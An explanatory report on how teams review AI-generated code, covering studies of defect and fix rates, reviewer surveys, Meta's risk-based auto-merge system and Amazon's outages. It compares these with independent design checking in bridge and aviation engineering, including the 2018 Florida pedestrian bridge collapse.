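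The follow-up repeated the comparison in 88 ways, varying how it tracked lines, what it counted as a change and how it calculated uncertainty. For code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, these choices altered the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on them. In comparisons across repositories that treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three found this after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. Any single figure for how long AI code lasts should therefore be treated with caution.

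### Fixes after merging

Later bug fixes are more direct evidence of defects than code lifetime, although they reveal only the defects that someone has found. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed agent code at about the same overall rate as human code, but made corrective changes to it at a 46% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues repeated this analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit, so the 46% figure is uncertain.

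*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) used a narrower measure, counting later pull requests that verifiably fixed an earlier one. Within 30 days, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had such a fix, and half of these fixes arrived within a week. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories, which would put the human rate at roughly 2.8%. Another 'later change' measure, which counted anything that looked like a fix, gave 22.9% for agent pull requests, so studies that don't verify fixes could greatly overstate the problem.

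The difference in fix rates is modest, but the number of fixes also grows with the number of pull requests merged. If a team merges 100 human-written pull requests a month, about three will soon need a fix. If it switches to agents and merges 136, about six will, at the agents' rate of 4.5%. Company records do not show bug reports rising like this, perhaps because the companies' developers still write or closely supervise much of the code.

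In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 70% of the verified fixes to agents' work came from the agent that had done the work. This saves people time and may work well for a crash or a failing test. It is riskier if the original error was a misunderstanding, because the same tool may repeat it. When Rahman and colleagues counted modifications of every kind, people made most of them, so the 70% figure does not mean that agents maintain their code by themselves.

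Xia and Miller also offer some evidence that review reduces the maintenance burden from agent code. The burden was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. On that estimate, a project that merges 60% of its changes without review would have about a third more of this burden than one that merges 10%.

This is a correlation between projects, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways. Weak tests and existing technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) were also associated with a heavier burden, though not significantly. The measure of review has the same weakness as the counts by Duma and colleagues, because someone will have read some changes that have no recorded review. If many of those changes were read, the true benefit of reading the code could be larger than estimated.

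### Agents that extend their own code

Repositories mix the work of many people and tools, so they rarely show what happens when an agent builds only on its own earlier code, including its mistakes. The *SlopCodeBench* tasks isolate that situation. Nobody reviews the code between steps, and each step starts in a new session with only the existing code and the next set of requirements. The agent never sees the tests that determine its score.

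None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed any of the 36 problems without failing a test along the way. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 steps and passed the tests for the step's new requirements at 28.1%. So at nearly half of the steps where it met the new requirements, it failed a test for an older one, because it had carried an earlier mistake forward or had broken something that used to work.

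These error rates are far above the 2% per step used in the earlier calculation of how errors build up over ten steps, partly because the tests include many unusual cases that the requirements imply but do not spell out. On the tests of core behaviour alone, GPT-5.5 succeeded at about 67% of the steps. Stronger models have come out since and would probably score higher.

The code also became harder to work with. The share of wasteful or duplicated lines rose in about three-quarters of the runs, and the average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was about twice as wordy and had about twice as much of its complexity in already complex functions. The human projects also deteriorated more slowly. However, their maintainers could review and tidy the code as they went, so the comparison doesn't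 separate the effect of human authorship from that of review.

Orlanski and colleagues also instructed the agents to write cleaner code. The code was up to a third less wordy at first, but it then deteriorated just as fast with each new requirement. The instructions also raised the average cost of a step by 12% and slightly lowered the share of correct solutions. A reviewer who could ask for a redesign between steps might slow the decline, but the benchmark did not test that.

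## How teams divide review between tools and people

Repository records contain comments and merges but rarely the reasons behind them, so researchers also ask reviewers directly. Newman and colleagues interviewed and surveyed reviewers at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. They chose most of the interviewees for their heavy reviewing loads. For the survey, which ran in July and August 2026, they emailed a random sample of people who had recently commented on a change, and about 9% replied.

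### What reviewers say has changed

Most of these developers said their reviewing had moved toward design and intent, and the interviews suggest two causes. AI tools that reliably clear up small defects give people time for larger questions, but even when the tools are unreliable, the volume of work can force reviewers to skim the details. Only the first cause is good for quality, and the two can't be distinguished using the survey data.

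Developers also spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem (56% agreed and 15% disagreed). One interviewee said that models tend to add things nobody needs, and that when he or she asks whether the author meant to include them, the author often says no.

The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less common since people began using AI to write code.

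| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

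Descriptions seem to have improved, perhaps because more changes now have one. Interviewees still complained that AI-written descriptions often leave out why the author made the change.

Interviewees also described authors who submit AI-generated work without taking responsibility for it. When asked about a choice in the code, some authors reply that the AI did it and they left it that way. One reviewer spent time coaching an author's agent through review comments while the author only passed messages along, and the agent still failed. The survey supports only part of this complaint. Respondents more often met authors who could not explain their changes, but less often met repeated mistakes or authors who ignored feedback. The interviewees reviewed more than most people, and many worked with old code that AI handles poorly, so this burden may fall mainly on the busiest reviewers.

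In a survey, 56% of respondents said that keeping pace with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. This could be because overloaded reviewers probably turn to AI for help, as one interviewee did after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The comparison is also limited because 82% of respondents had used AI for review, which left few non-users to compare them with.

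Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Faster reviews may bring no relief if there are more of them. For example, if AI cuts the time per review by 20% but the number of reviews rises by 40%, total reviewing time rises by 12%. People may also misjudge their own speed, as developers did in METR's first trial.

The most common complaint about AI reviewers was that they missed important issues, which 54% said happened at least half the time. Almost as many (46%) worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, a concern about automation bias.

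### Who bears the cost, and what evidence reviewers want

When authors skip their own checks, reviewers have to do that work with less knowledge of the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (both Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) examine this problem. Both papers report answers from 239 practitioners in 31 countries, apparently the same people, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

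Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% of respondents had seen the number that needed review rise. About 61% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, including 26% who called them a major one. The first paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers take on when an author has not explained, tested or taken responsibility for generated code.

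Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For low-risk cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a human-written change and 74% an AI-written one. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, the figures were 52% and 20%. This was the largest gap between human-written and AI-written changes among the eight types studied, probably because tests may not reveal that refactoring has altered how the code handles a rare case. For security-sensitive code, few would accept either kind (8% and 5%).

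These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The questions about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about *human* explanation, which may have prompted people to want it.

In the second paper, 55% of respondents said working through the critical cases themselves would be enough to justify approving an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. If ownership were unclear, 29% would pause over an AI-written change, about twice the share for human-written changes.

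Before they start reading an AI-written change, 67% of respondents want it to pass its tests and 57% want a clear description of its intent. About 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. If the description is vague and generic, 65% would postpone or skip the review. Only 19% said they apply the same criteria for starting a review regardless of who wrote the code.

These papers rely on what people say they do or would do, and in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, such accounts did not reliably match behaviour. The papers give a good indication of what reviewers want from authors, but they do not show that changes submitted with this evidence contain fewer defects.

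Engineering managers also report problems with AI-written code in surveys, but companies that sell tools often pay for these surveys, as CodeRabbit did for LeadDev's survey on review capacity. Undo, which makes debugging software, published another survey, which LeadDev covered in October 2026 in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Undo asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies about the previous six months. About 81% reported at least one production incident or outage linked to their use of AI coding tools, and 79% said releases were no faster than before AI.

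The company Undo benefits if managers believe that AI code needs more debugging. The 81% figure is hard to interpret because large companies had incidents before AI, and a yes-or-no question does not measure whether they now have more. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before the team fully understands it, but few managers could know that proportion accurately.

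### A division of labour in five steps

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers favoured moving work from reviewers to authors and tools. The sequence below combines the practices they preferred with evidence about which errors each kind of check catches. No study has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Errors it suits | Context it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own check | Misread requests, unneeded additions, descriptions that don't match the code | The request, and what the author told the agent | The author trusts the agent or shares its wrong assumption |
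| Tests and static analysis | Crashes, broken older features, known unsafe patterns | Expected results taken from the specification | An agent derives the expected results from its own faulty code |
| AI first pass | Faulty logic, missed cases, conflicts with other files | The request, the whole codebase and the team's written conventions | It misses unwritten rules, or its false alarms hide real problems |
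| Domain or security reviewer | Wrong business rules or units, ways for an attacker to get in | Specialist knowledge and the affected part of the system | The specialist is overloaded, or looks only where the AI commented |
| Code owner's approval | Poor design, harm to other modules, changes nobody needs | The code's history and who depends on it | The owner treats the earlier checks as proof and approves without reading |

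Developers most support required self-review, in which authors check their own code by hand or with an AI tool. About 41% had used it or seen it used, and about 27% named it among the two most helpful practices, more than chose any of the other 13 listed. One manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then uses AI to check whether they did. This lets authors fix small problems before a colleague has to read the agent's comments.

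Teams can also wait to request a human review until the tests pass and the author has dealt with the AI's findings. Otherwise a colleague may read a version that the author is about to rewrite. The remaining errors will be ones that tests and AI are bad at finding, so the human reviewers need knowledge that the tools lack.

The AI first pass works best when the reviewer starts with a fresh context and sees the request and the codebase, but not the author's reasoning. Of the respondents, 55% had added their team's expectations to an AI reviewer's instructions. The same share had used several passes or several agents, which ranked among the most helpful ways to improve AI review, although interviewees noticed that the agents sometimes found the same issues.

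Writing down what experienced colleagues know helps coding agents as well as AI reviewers. One interviewee worked in a repository with more than 22,000 projects, where an agent may never find out how the team solved the same problem elsewhere. But another interviewee said that agents sometimes follow recorded decisions more strictly than anyone intended.

The last two steps depend on people who are scarce, since most reviews already go to those who know the code. In a small team, the specialist and the code owner may be the same person. That saves time but gives the team one less chance to notice what the specialist takes for granted.

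In the billing example, where a $15 late fee became fifteen cents, the author could have found the mistake by applying the fee to a sample invoice and checking the total. Rereading the code would not have helped if the author also thought the field held dollars.

The agent's own test contained the same mistake, but a test that started with an invoice displayed as $120.00 and checked for $135.00 would have failed. If the codebase had used a separate data type for amounts in cents, an automated check could also have rejected code that added a plain number to them.

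If an AI reviewer had then failed to check the field's unit, a billing specialist would probably have noticed the error. The code owner's job would have been to ask which other modules read the field and to make sure the instalment feature did not copy the field's meaning from the late-fee code.

### Routing by risk at Meta

Few teams can give every change all five steps. Routing changes by risk reserves people's time for those most likely to do harm, and Meta has published the most detailed account of this approach. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that the number of lines in each change that a person submitted roughly doubled. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now submits about three times as much code. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth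 in the number of changes to AI agents but does not explain the calculation. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Meta's response is a system called RADAR, which merges some changes without a human reader. It first sorts changes by source. Some come from a program that applies a fixed rule, such as renaming a function everywhere. For these, people vet the rule once, and the individual changes skip AI review. A change written by an AI model has to pass three checks:

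- fixed exclusions, which cover open-source code and code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting;
- a risk score, from a model that predicts whether a change will cause an incident;
- an AI reviewer, which must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find no sign of risk.

For RADAR to approve an AI-written change, the change must usually be among the safest 20% by risk score. The limit is the safest 50% for recurring tasks with a good record, including no incidents in the previous 60 days, and RADAR caps how many changes each task can merge in a day. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. For human-written changes, the default limit is the safest 5%. Some of these merge at once and get a human review afterwards, and the safest get no human review.

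RADAR reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged 332,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were later reversed at a third of the rate for other changes and caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. The paper also reports a 330% reduction in the median time to finish a change, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed.

The low incident rate is weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews, because it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the paper's example, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause only 40% of the incidents, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. Much of the difference in incident rates could therefore come from this selection rather than from the AI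 review.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal. They say safety stayed stable after Meta loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they don't report separate incident rates for before and after. Meta could test whether human review would have prevented more incidents by sending a random share of the eligible changes to people and comparing the results.

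The evidence therefore shows that routing works at a large scale and saves time, but not that it catches as many errors as human reviewers would. Rules that always send certain changes to a person matter as much as the risk score. A rule that every billing change needs a human reader would have sent the late-fee change to one even if a risk model had rated it safe.

### Small changes, disclosure and stated intent

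Keeping changes small was standard advice long before AI. Reviewers still want small changes, and half of the respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* would postpone a very large AI-written change that the author had not divided into parts. The best experimental support is indirect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, as described by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision, and they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. But complexity is not the same as size, and nobody in these studies tested whether reviewers catch more errors when an agent's work is divided into smaller changes. Keeping the change small would not have helped in the billing case, because code outside the change made the line wrong.

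The case that disclosing AI use helps catch errors is weak. Some interviewees in Newman and colleagues' study said disclosure changes what they look for. They check the logic of each condition in human-written code, and for AI-written code they also ask whether anyone needs the change. Others found disclosures useless or thought the degree of AI involvement was too hard to label.

Experiments on labeling AI-generated code have had mixed results. Khojah and colleagues found that an AI label led people to look longer at code, but Singh and colleagues found that labels had no clear effect on which revisions developers accepted. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants saw each code author's name, photo and role before reviewing four pieces of code. The author's seniority biased their reviews, but disclosure of AI use did not. Disclosure may still be worth requiring so that teams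 can trace problems later.

Some developers support stating intent before anyone writes code, but the practice has not been tested directly. About 26% of survey respondents chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent or decisions as one of the two most helpful practices, almost as many as chose self-review. One interviewee asks the team to write a short plan that gives the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change.

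Writing the statement first helps because a summary that an agent writes afterwards describes what the code does, so it can repeat the code's mistake. For the late fee, such a summary might read "adds 15 to the amount due". A statement written beforehand could say that a customer who owes $120.00 should owe $135.00 after the fee, and a person or a test could check the result against it.

### Rules in open-source projects

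Open-source maintainers often review work from strangers and cannot rely on an employer's rules to make authors answer questions. Hora and Robbes, as described by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. A later analysis of 281 policies found a similar pattern.

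Projects differ mainly in what they hold the contributor responsible for. Some restrict or reject AI-generated work because of concerns about its origin, its quality or who will be responsible for it. Others allow it if a person understands the change, has checked it and will maintain it. Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, requires human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues. The guidelines of OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, also require this.

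A ban on AI-generated code is hard to enforce because maintainers can rarely tell how someone produced each line, and a rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use depends on their honesty. A rule that contributors must understand their work is easier to apply. A maintainer can ask a question about the change and close the pull request if the answer is poor or never comes. Asking still takes time, and a contributor can have an AI agent write the answer.

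The evidence on whether these policies work is limited. Chen and colleagues found more disclosure and richer review discussions in projects with explicit AI policies, but projects that write such policies may already have had more attentive maintainers.

Strict rules can also discourage newcomers. Earlier research by Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors made up about 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A rule aimed at low-effort AI submissions therefore affects many people. Losing their work would do a project little immediate harm, but some of them might have become maintainers. Most respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* preferred some form of conditional review to automatically closing newcomers' suspected AI submissions, but some had stopped writing educational comments on work that looked like unedited AI output.

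### Amazon's outages and the disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). A briefing note for an internal meeting about the failures mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times, which obtained the note, reported that someone deleted a reference to AI from it before the meeting.

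Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused the outages. It says the incidents were unrelated to one another and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and to systems that let the error spread too far.

According to the headline of the Ars Technica article, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval, and it also denies reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

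NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported a broader rule at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems would need two reviewers and would have to document each change in an approval tool. If the rule applied to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial that it had a special rule for AI.

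According to the same report, the documents state that Amazon's AI tool Q contributed to an incident on March 2 that led to 120,000 lost orders. They attribute a larger outage on March 5, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. The public evidence does not establish that AI wrote the code behind either outage. If the account of March 5 is right, more reviewers would not have prevented that outage unless the system had also stopped people from bypassing review.

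The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools caused at least two outages in its cloud business. Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption in December 2025 but blamed it on a person's mistake in setting access controls, according to GeekWire.

In October 2026, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to stress outcomes over the tools they use. Terkowitz (2026) announced the change in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the emphasis is on results for customers rather than on how much engineers use AI.

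### Whether some changes may merge without a human reader

Some companies no longer require people to read AI-generated code. Newman and colleagues cite OpenAI and StrongDM, which have both built systems where agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

Supporters argue that people cannot keep up and that required approvals often involve little reading. The survey gives this some support, since more than half of respondents said that code review drains them more than it used to and that they have less patience for it. Approval without reading adds delay and false confidence. Having to read thousands of routine changes could also make people less attentive to a dangerous one.

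Opponents point to security and accountability, the reasons behind Debian's and OWASP's rules. They also value what people learn by reviewing. One interviewee who had built a review agent was reluctant to let it run unattended because reviewing is their main way of knowing what is happening in the product. The experiment by Shen and colleagues also suggests that AI reviewers still miss too much to replace people everywhere.

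Both sides have a point, because they tend to have different changes in mind. When a fixed rule renames a function in 5,000 places, a person who reads the rule and a few results will learn more than one who skims all 5,000. That isn't true of a new late fee, because whether it is correct depends on facts outside the code. Meta's results support merging changes like the rename unread, if the team can quickly reverse them and a named person is responsible for the rule. They do not support a general ban on human review like StrongDM's, since Meta excludes sensitive code and has people review changes that fail its checks.

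Teams may also start merging unread code without deciding to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research from early 2024 to mid-2026. Throughout that period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For accounts that submitted unusually large volumes of code, the review rate fell below 30%. Few projects are likely to have chosen that rate deliberately, and a maintainer who is short of time may not start by skipping review of the safest changes, as Meta's system does.

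## Independent checking of engineering designs outside software

Most software teams choose their own approval rules, but public authorities usually decide how independently a bridge design must be checked before construction starts. Errors in a built bridge are also harder to reverse than errors in merged code.

### Graded checks for British highway structures

In the early 1970s, four large structures failed during construction, in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria. The British government then began to require a certificate that someone independent had checked a design and its calculations. Officials would still examine the design's criteria and methods, but not the computations. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, gives this history and the resulting rules in *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025). It has since replaced the February 2025 version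 described here.

The rules place each structure in one of four categories. Categories 0 and 1 cover routine work that follows the published standards in every respect, such as a single span of less than 20 metres. Another engineer, who may belong to the design team, has to check these designs. Category 3 covers complex structures, including any with a span over 50 metres, an unconventional design, or post-tensioned concrete (concrete held in compression by tightened steel rods or cables). A team from a separate organisation has to check them. Everything else is in category 2 and needs a separate check team, which may work for the same organisation as the designers. The approving authority can move a structure up or down a category after considering how complex it is and what would happen if it failed.

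In every category, the checker must build a separate calculation model and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, so a wrong number in the designer's spreadsheet can't pass straight into the check. The two may compare results as they go and use the same method of analysis. The checker must also confirm that the drawings match the calculations.

For most structures, the designer and the checker share one document, the approval in principle, which records the agreed loads, standards and methods and is signed by both. If the document leaves out a load, both may miss it, just as software reviewers can all trust the same faulty specification. The authority reduces this risk by examining the document before detailed design begins. It also settles disagreements between designer and checker, and construction can't start until the authority has accepted their certificates.

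### Independence in aviation software

DO-178C, the main standard for certifying aircraft software, also requires more independence where failure would do more harm. It sets objectives for developing and testing the software, some of which need independent verification. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the following numbers.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
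|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Level A, the strictest level, has only nine more objectives than level C but requires independence for 25 more, so the two levels differ mainly in who has to do the verification.

Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than an item's developer, or sometimes a tool, verifies the item. The person verifying it can be a colleague on the same project. How to apply the idea isn't always obvious, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, published a paper, *FTP1041* (2024), to clarify what independence means for a single objective in a related standard on software tools.

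The next table compares these arrangements with the review that Florida required for complex bridges in 2016.

| Arrangement | Different person | Different team | Different firm | Different model or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British categories 0 and 1 | Yes | Not required | Not required | Separate model; same method allowed |
| British category 2 | Yes | Yes | Not required | Separate model; same method allowed |
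| British category 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate model; same method allowed |
| DO-178C, where it requires independence | Yes | Not required | Not required | No general requirement |
| Florida, complex bridges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Different programs and separate processes |

On paper, Florida's rule kept the most things separate. A bridge that went through this review still collapsed.

### The design error in the Florida bridge

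On March 15, 2018, a partly built pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road where cars were waiting at a red light. Six people died and ten were injured. The account below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019). Engineers designed and reviewed the bridge with conventional analysis software, not AI.

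The bridge had a concrete deck and canopy, joined by a single row of upright and sloping concrete members. With only one row, the failure of one member or joint could bring down the whole span. At the north end, a sloping member called member 11 pushed down and outward on the deck. The outward part of that force tended to slide the joint off the end of the deck. Steel bars across the joint resisted the sliding, as did friction from the weight that pressed the two surfaces together.

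The design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, underestimated the sliding force. It had four computer models of the bridge but took its figures for the joints from only two. These gave a force on the north joint below 1,000 kips (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). Another of the firm's models gave about 2,000 kips. After the collapse, four analysts at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge with a different software package and got results between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG had ignored the higher figure.

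FIGG also overestimated how much force the joint could resist. With the values it chose for friction and for the bond between the surfaces, the design code's formula becomes

resistance = 0.9 × (*Af* + *P*)

Here *A* is the area of steel crossing the joint, *f* is the strength of the steel (60 kips per square inch), and *P* is the permanent force pressing the surfaces together. Designers usually multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 as a precaution, because weight normally adds to the load the structure must carry. At this joint, weight helped by pressing the surfaces together, so the cautious choice was to count less of it. The Federal Highway Administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 in such cases and considers 1.0 the highest that can reasonably be justified. FIGG used 1.25 and also counted temporary loads, such as pedestrians. If the true pressing force were 1,000 kips, a factor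 of 1.25 would raise it to 1,250 kips in the calculation, while the recommended factor would reduce it to 900.

As a result, the design put 4.8 square inches of steel across the joint, about a quarter of the roughly 18 square inches the joint needed.

A reviewer could easily miss the mistake in the factor, because 1.25 is correct in much of a bridge calculation. Similarly, the 15 in the late-fee code in the invented billing example looked right because it matched the number in the request. To find either error, someone has to check what the number is used for in that place.

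### What the reviewer checked

Florida's design manual required a separate firm to verify the design independently. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had not budgeted for an outside reviewer. After the state insisted on one in June 2016, FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering firm, bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

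Its engineer built a new model in a different program, so the review was independent in every way listed in the table above. But the model treated the finished bridge as one structure, and the engineer examined the forces within the members without analysing the joints or the stages of construction. In the theory of complementary reviewers, a reviewer who never examines a joint has a probability of 1 of missing any error in it, however different that reviewer is from the designer.

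The parties disagreed about what Louis Berger had been asked to check. Its engineer told investigators that construction stages were outside the scope. The engineer had also suggested analysing the joints, but FIGG had not agreed to the time and money for it. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had narrowed the scope in the contract. It concluded in its detailed analysis that the applicable bridge standards required a check of the construction stages, but wrote in its summary that no specific guideline called for one. The state's manual did not expressly require reviewers to check every joint.

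The review was therefore narrower in practice than its written remit, and the paperwork did not disclose this. Louis Berger signed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. Anyone who relied on those letters would have assumed that the review covered the joints, which it did not. If the letters had listed what the review left out, the state could have objected.

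Leaving out the joints may have mattered more than leaving out the construction stages. FIGG got about 2,000 kips from a model of the finished bridge, and Louis Berger also modeled the finished bridge. Louis Berger's existing model might therefore have been enough to find the problem, if the firm had calculated the sliding force at the north joint and compared it with the joint's strength. This is an inference, and investigators did not assess how accurate FIGG's higher figure was.

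The close agreement among the four government analysts also suggests that a second calculation of that force would have exposed the first error, though the analysts knew which joint had failed. The NTSB concluded only that the collapse might have been prevented if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint.

Louis Berger was not qualified for the job either. Florida required at least three engineers with five years' experience each in designing complex concrete bridges, and had rejected the firm's application in 2013. The state's website still listed the firm as qualified because of a data error. FIGG did not obtain the official letter that would have shown whether the firm was qualified, and the state did not check its own records when the certificates arrived.

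A second reviewer assigned the same scope would also have missed the error. A review of only the joints would have been cheaper and more likely to find it than another full model of the finished bridge.

Britain's rules would also have required a separate firm, since the span was 53 metres long and made of post-tensioned concrete. They add one useful safeguard for category 3 structures, where the authority must agree that the checker the designer proposes has the right experience. They also require a comprehensive examination of all aspects of the design. Florida's manual required a comprehensive review too, so that wording alone can't ensure that a reviewer with too little time will look at every joint.

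### Cracks that everyone saw

On February 24, 2018, workers removing the span's temporary supports heard a loud crack, and an inspection found cracking near the north joint. On March 10, crews moved the span into place above the road and released the tension in the steel rods inside member 11. The cracks then grew much worse. Two days later, the builder, MCM, sent FIGG photographs and described some of the cracks as rather large and of concern.

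FIGG answered the next morning, "We do not see this as a safety issue," and repeated that view until the day of the collapse. By then, some cracks were more than 40 times the width engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

FIGG decided to tighten the rods in member 11 again. Its engineer in charge reasoned that this would only return the span to an earlier condition, so it was not a design change and did not need independent review. NTSB disagreed. Tightening the rods could not mend cracked concrete, and the span now rested on different supports. Because the member sloped, the tightening also pushed the joint outward with about 1.6 times the force it added to hold the joint down.

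On the morning of March 15, FIGG presented its assessment to MCM, the university, the state transportation department and Bolton, Perez, the firm inspecting the construction. According to Bolton, Perez, someone at the meeting asked for a peer review of the repair work before it went ahead, but preparations to tighten the rods were already under way. The bridge collapsed that afternoon, just after the crew had tightened the rods, while the road below was still open.

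Four organisations besides FIGG knew about the cracks but relied on FIGG's judgement that the bridge was safe. FIGG had made the original error, so it was poorly placed to recognise what the cracks meant. Nobody outside FIGG had independently worked out why the concrete was cracking, although the number of people involved may have made the decision look well reviewed.

The repair needed an independent check as much as the original design did. Experiments on AI reviewers found a similar risk in software, where some of the reviewers' fixes broke working programs. A rule that exempts a repair from checking because it seems to restore an earlier state lets the person who proposed the repair decide whether it gets checked.

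### How far the evidence on AI-generated designs goes

Evidence on AI-generated structures, machine parts and chips is thinner than evidence on AI-written code, and it does not yet give a dependable rate of serious errors for any of the three. A reported success rate means little unless the reader knows how the designs were checked. The table lists what each kind of check can find in principle.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
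|---|---|---|
| Comparing a mechanical model with a reference shape | Wrong dimensions, missing holes or parts | A part that is too weak or that nobody can manufacture |
| Simulating a structure or part under load | Too much stress under the chosen loads | Loads, joints or construction stages that nobody included |
| Simulating a chip design | Wrong outputs for the inputs tried | Faults that only other inputs would trigger |
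| Formal proof of a chip design | Any conflict with the formal specification | Mistakes in the specification |
| Expert review | Unsafe assumptions, missing safety features, impractical details | Whatever the expert lacks the time, remit or knowledge to examine |

The Florida case illustrates why a simulation can't replace expert review. One of FIGG's simulations gave a far more realistic force than the figure the firm used, so the engineers' error was in choosing which result to use. If an AI system reports that a design has passed a simulation, someone still has to check whether the simulation included the right loads and whether anyone examined the joints.

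A faulty program can also pass because there were too few tests, as many of the agent-written programs did in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Engineers describe chips in code too and test them by simulation, so chip designs probably have a similar problem. A fault in a chip is much more expensive, because the maker can't easily change the circuit after manufacturing it.

Experts may also reject work that passes its tests, as the maintainers in METR's study often did. If the same is true of engineering designs, success rates from simulation alone will overstate how many designs an experienced engineer would approve. However, METR's rejection rate isn't a reliable estimate for bridges or gearboxes, because the tasks and tests are too different.

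A better study would give AI systems and human engineers the same realistic briefs, then have licensed engineers review the designs without knowing who had produced them. The reviewers would count the serious errors in each design and record which ones the simulations had missed. An error rate for AI would be hard to interpret without the human designs for comparison, because human engineers also make serious mistakes, as FIGG's did.

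AI could also make checks by a separate firm less independent. A checker at another company normally has different habits and tools. If both companies use the same AI model to set up their calculations, they may make the same wrong assumption without sharing any work. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, even when different companies built them. The British rules make the checker responsible for the accuracy of any program used in the check, but they do not require the checker to use a different program from the designer. An authority could ask both firms to declare which AI tools they used and for which steps.

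Cost is also a concern under the British system, because each complex design needs a complete second analysis. If AI makes designs cheaper to produce but not to check, clients will be tempted to cut the checking fee, which was already a problem in Florida.

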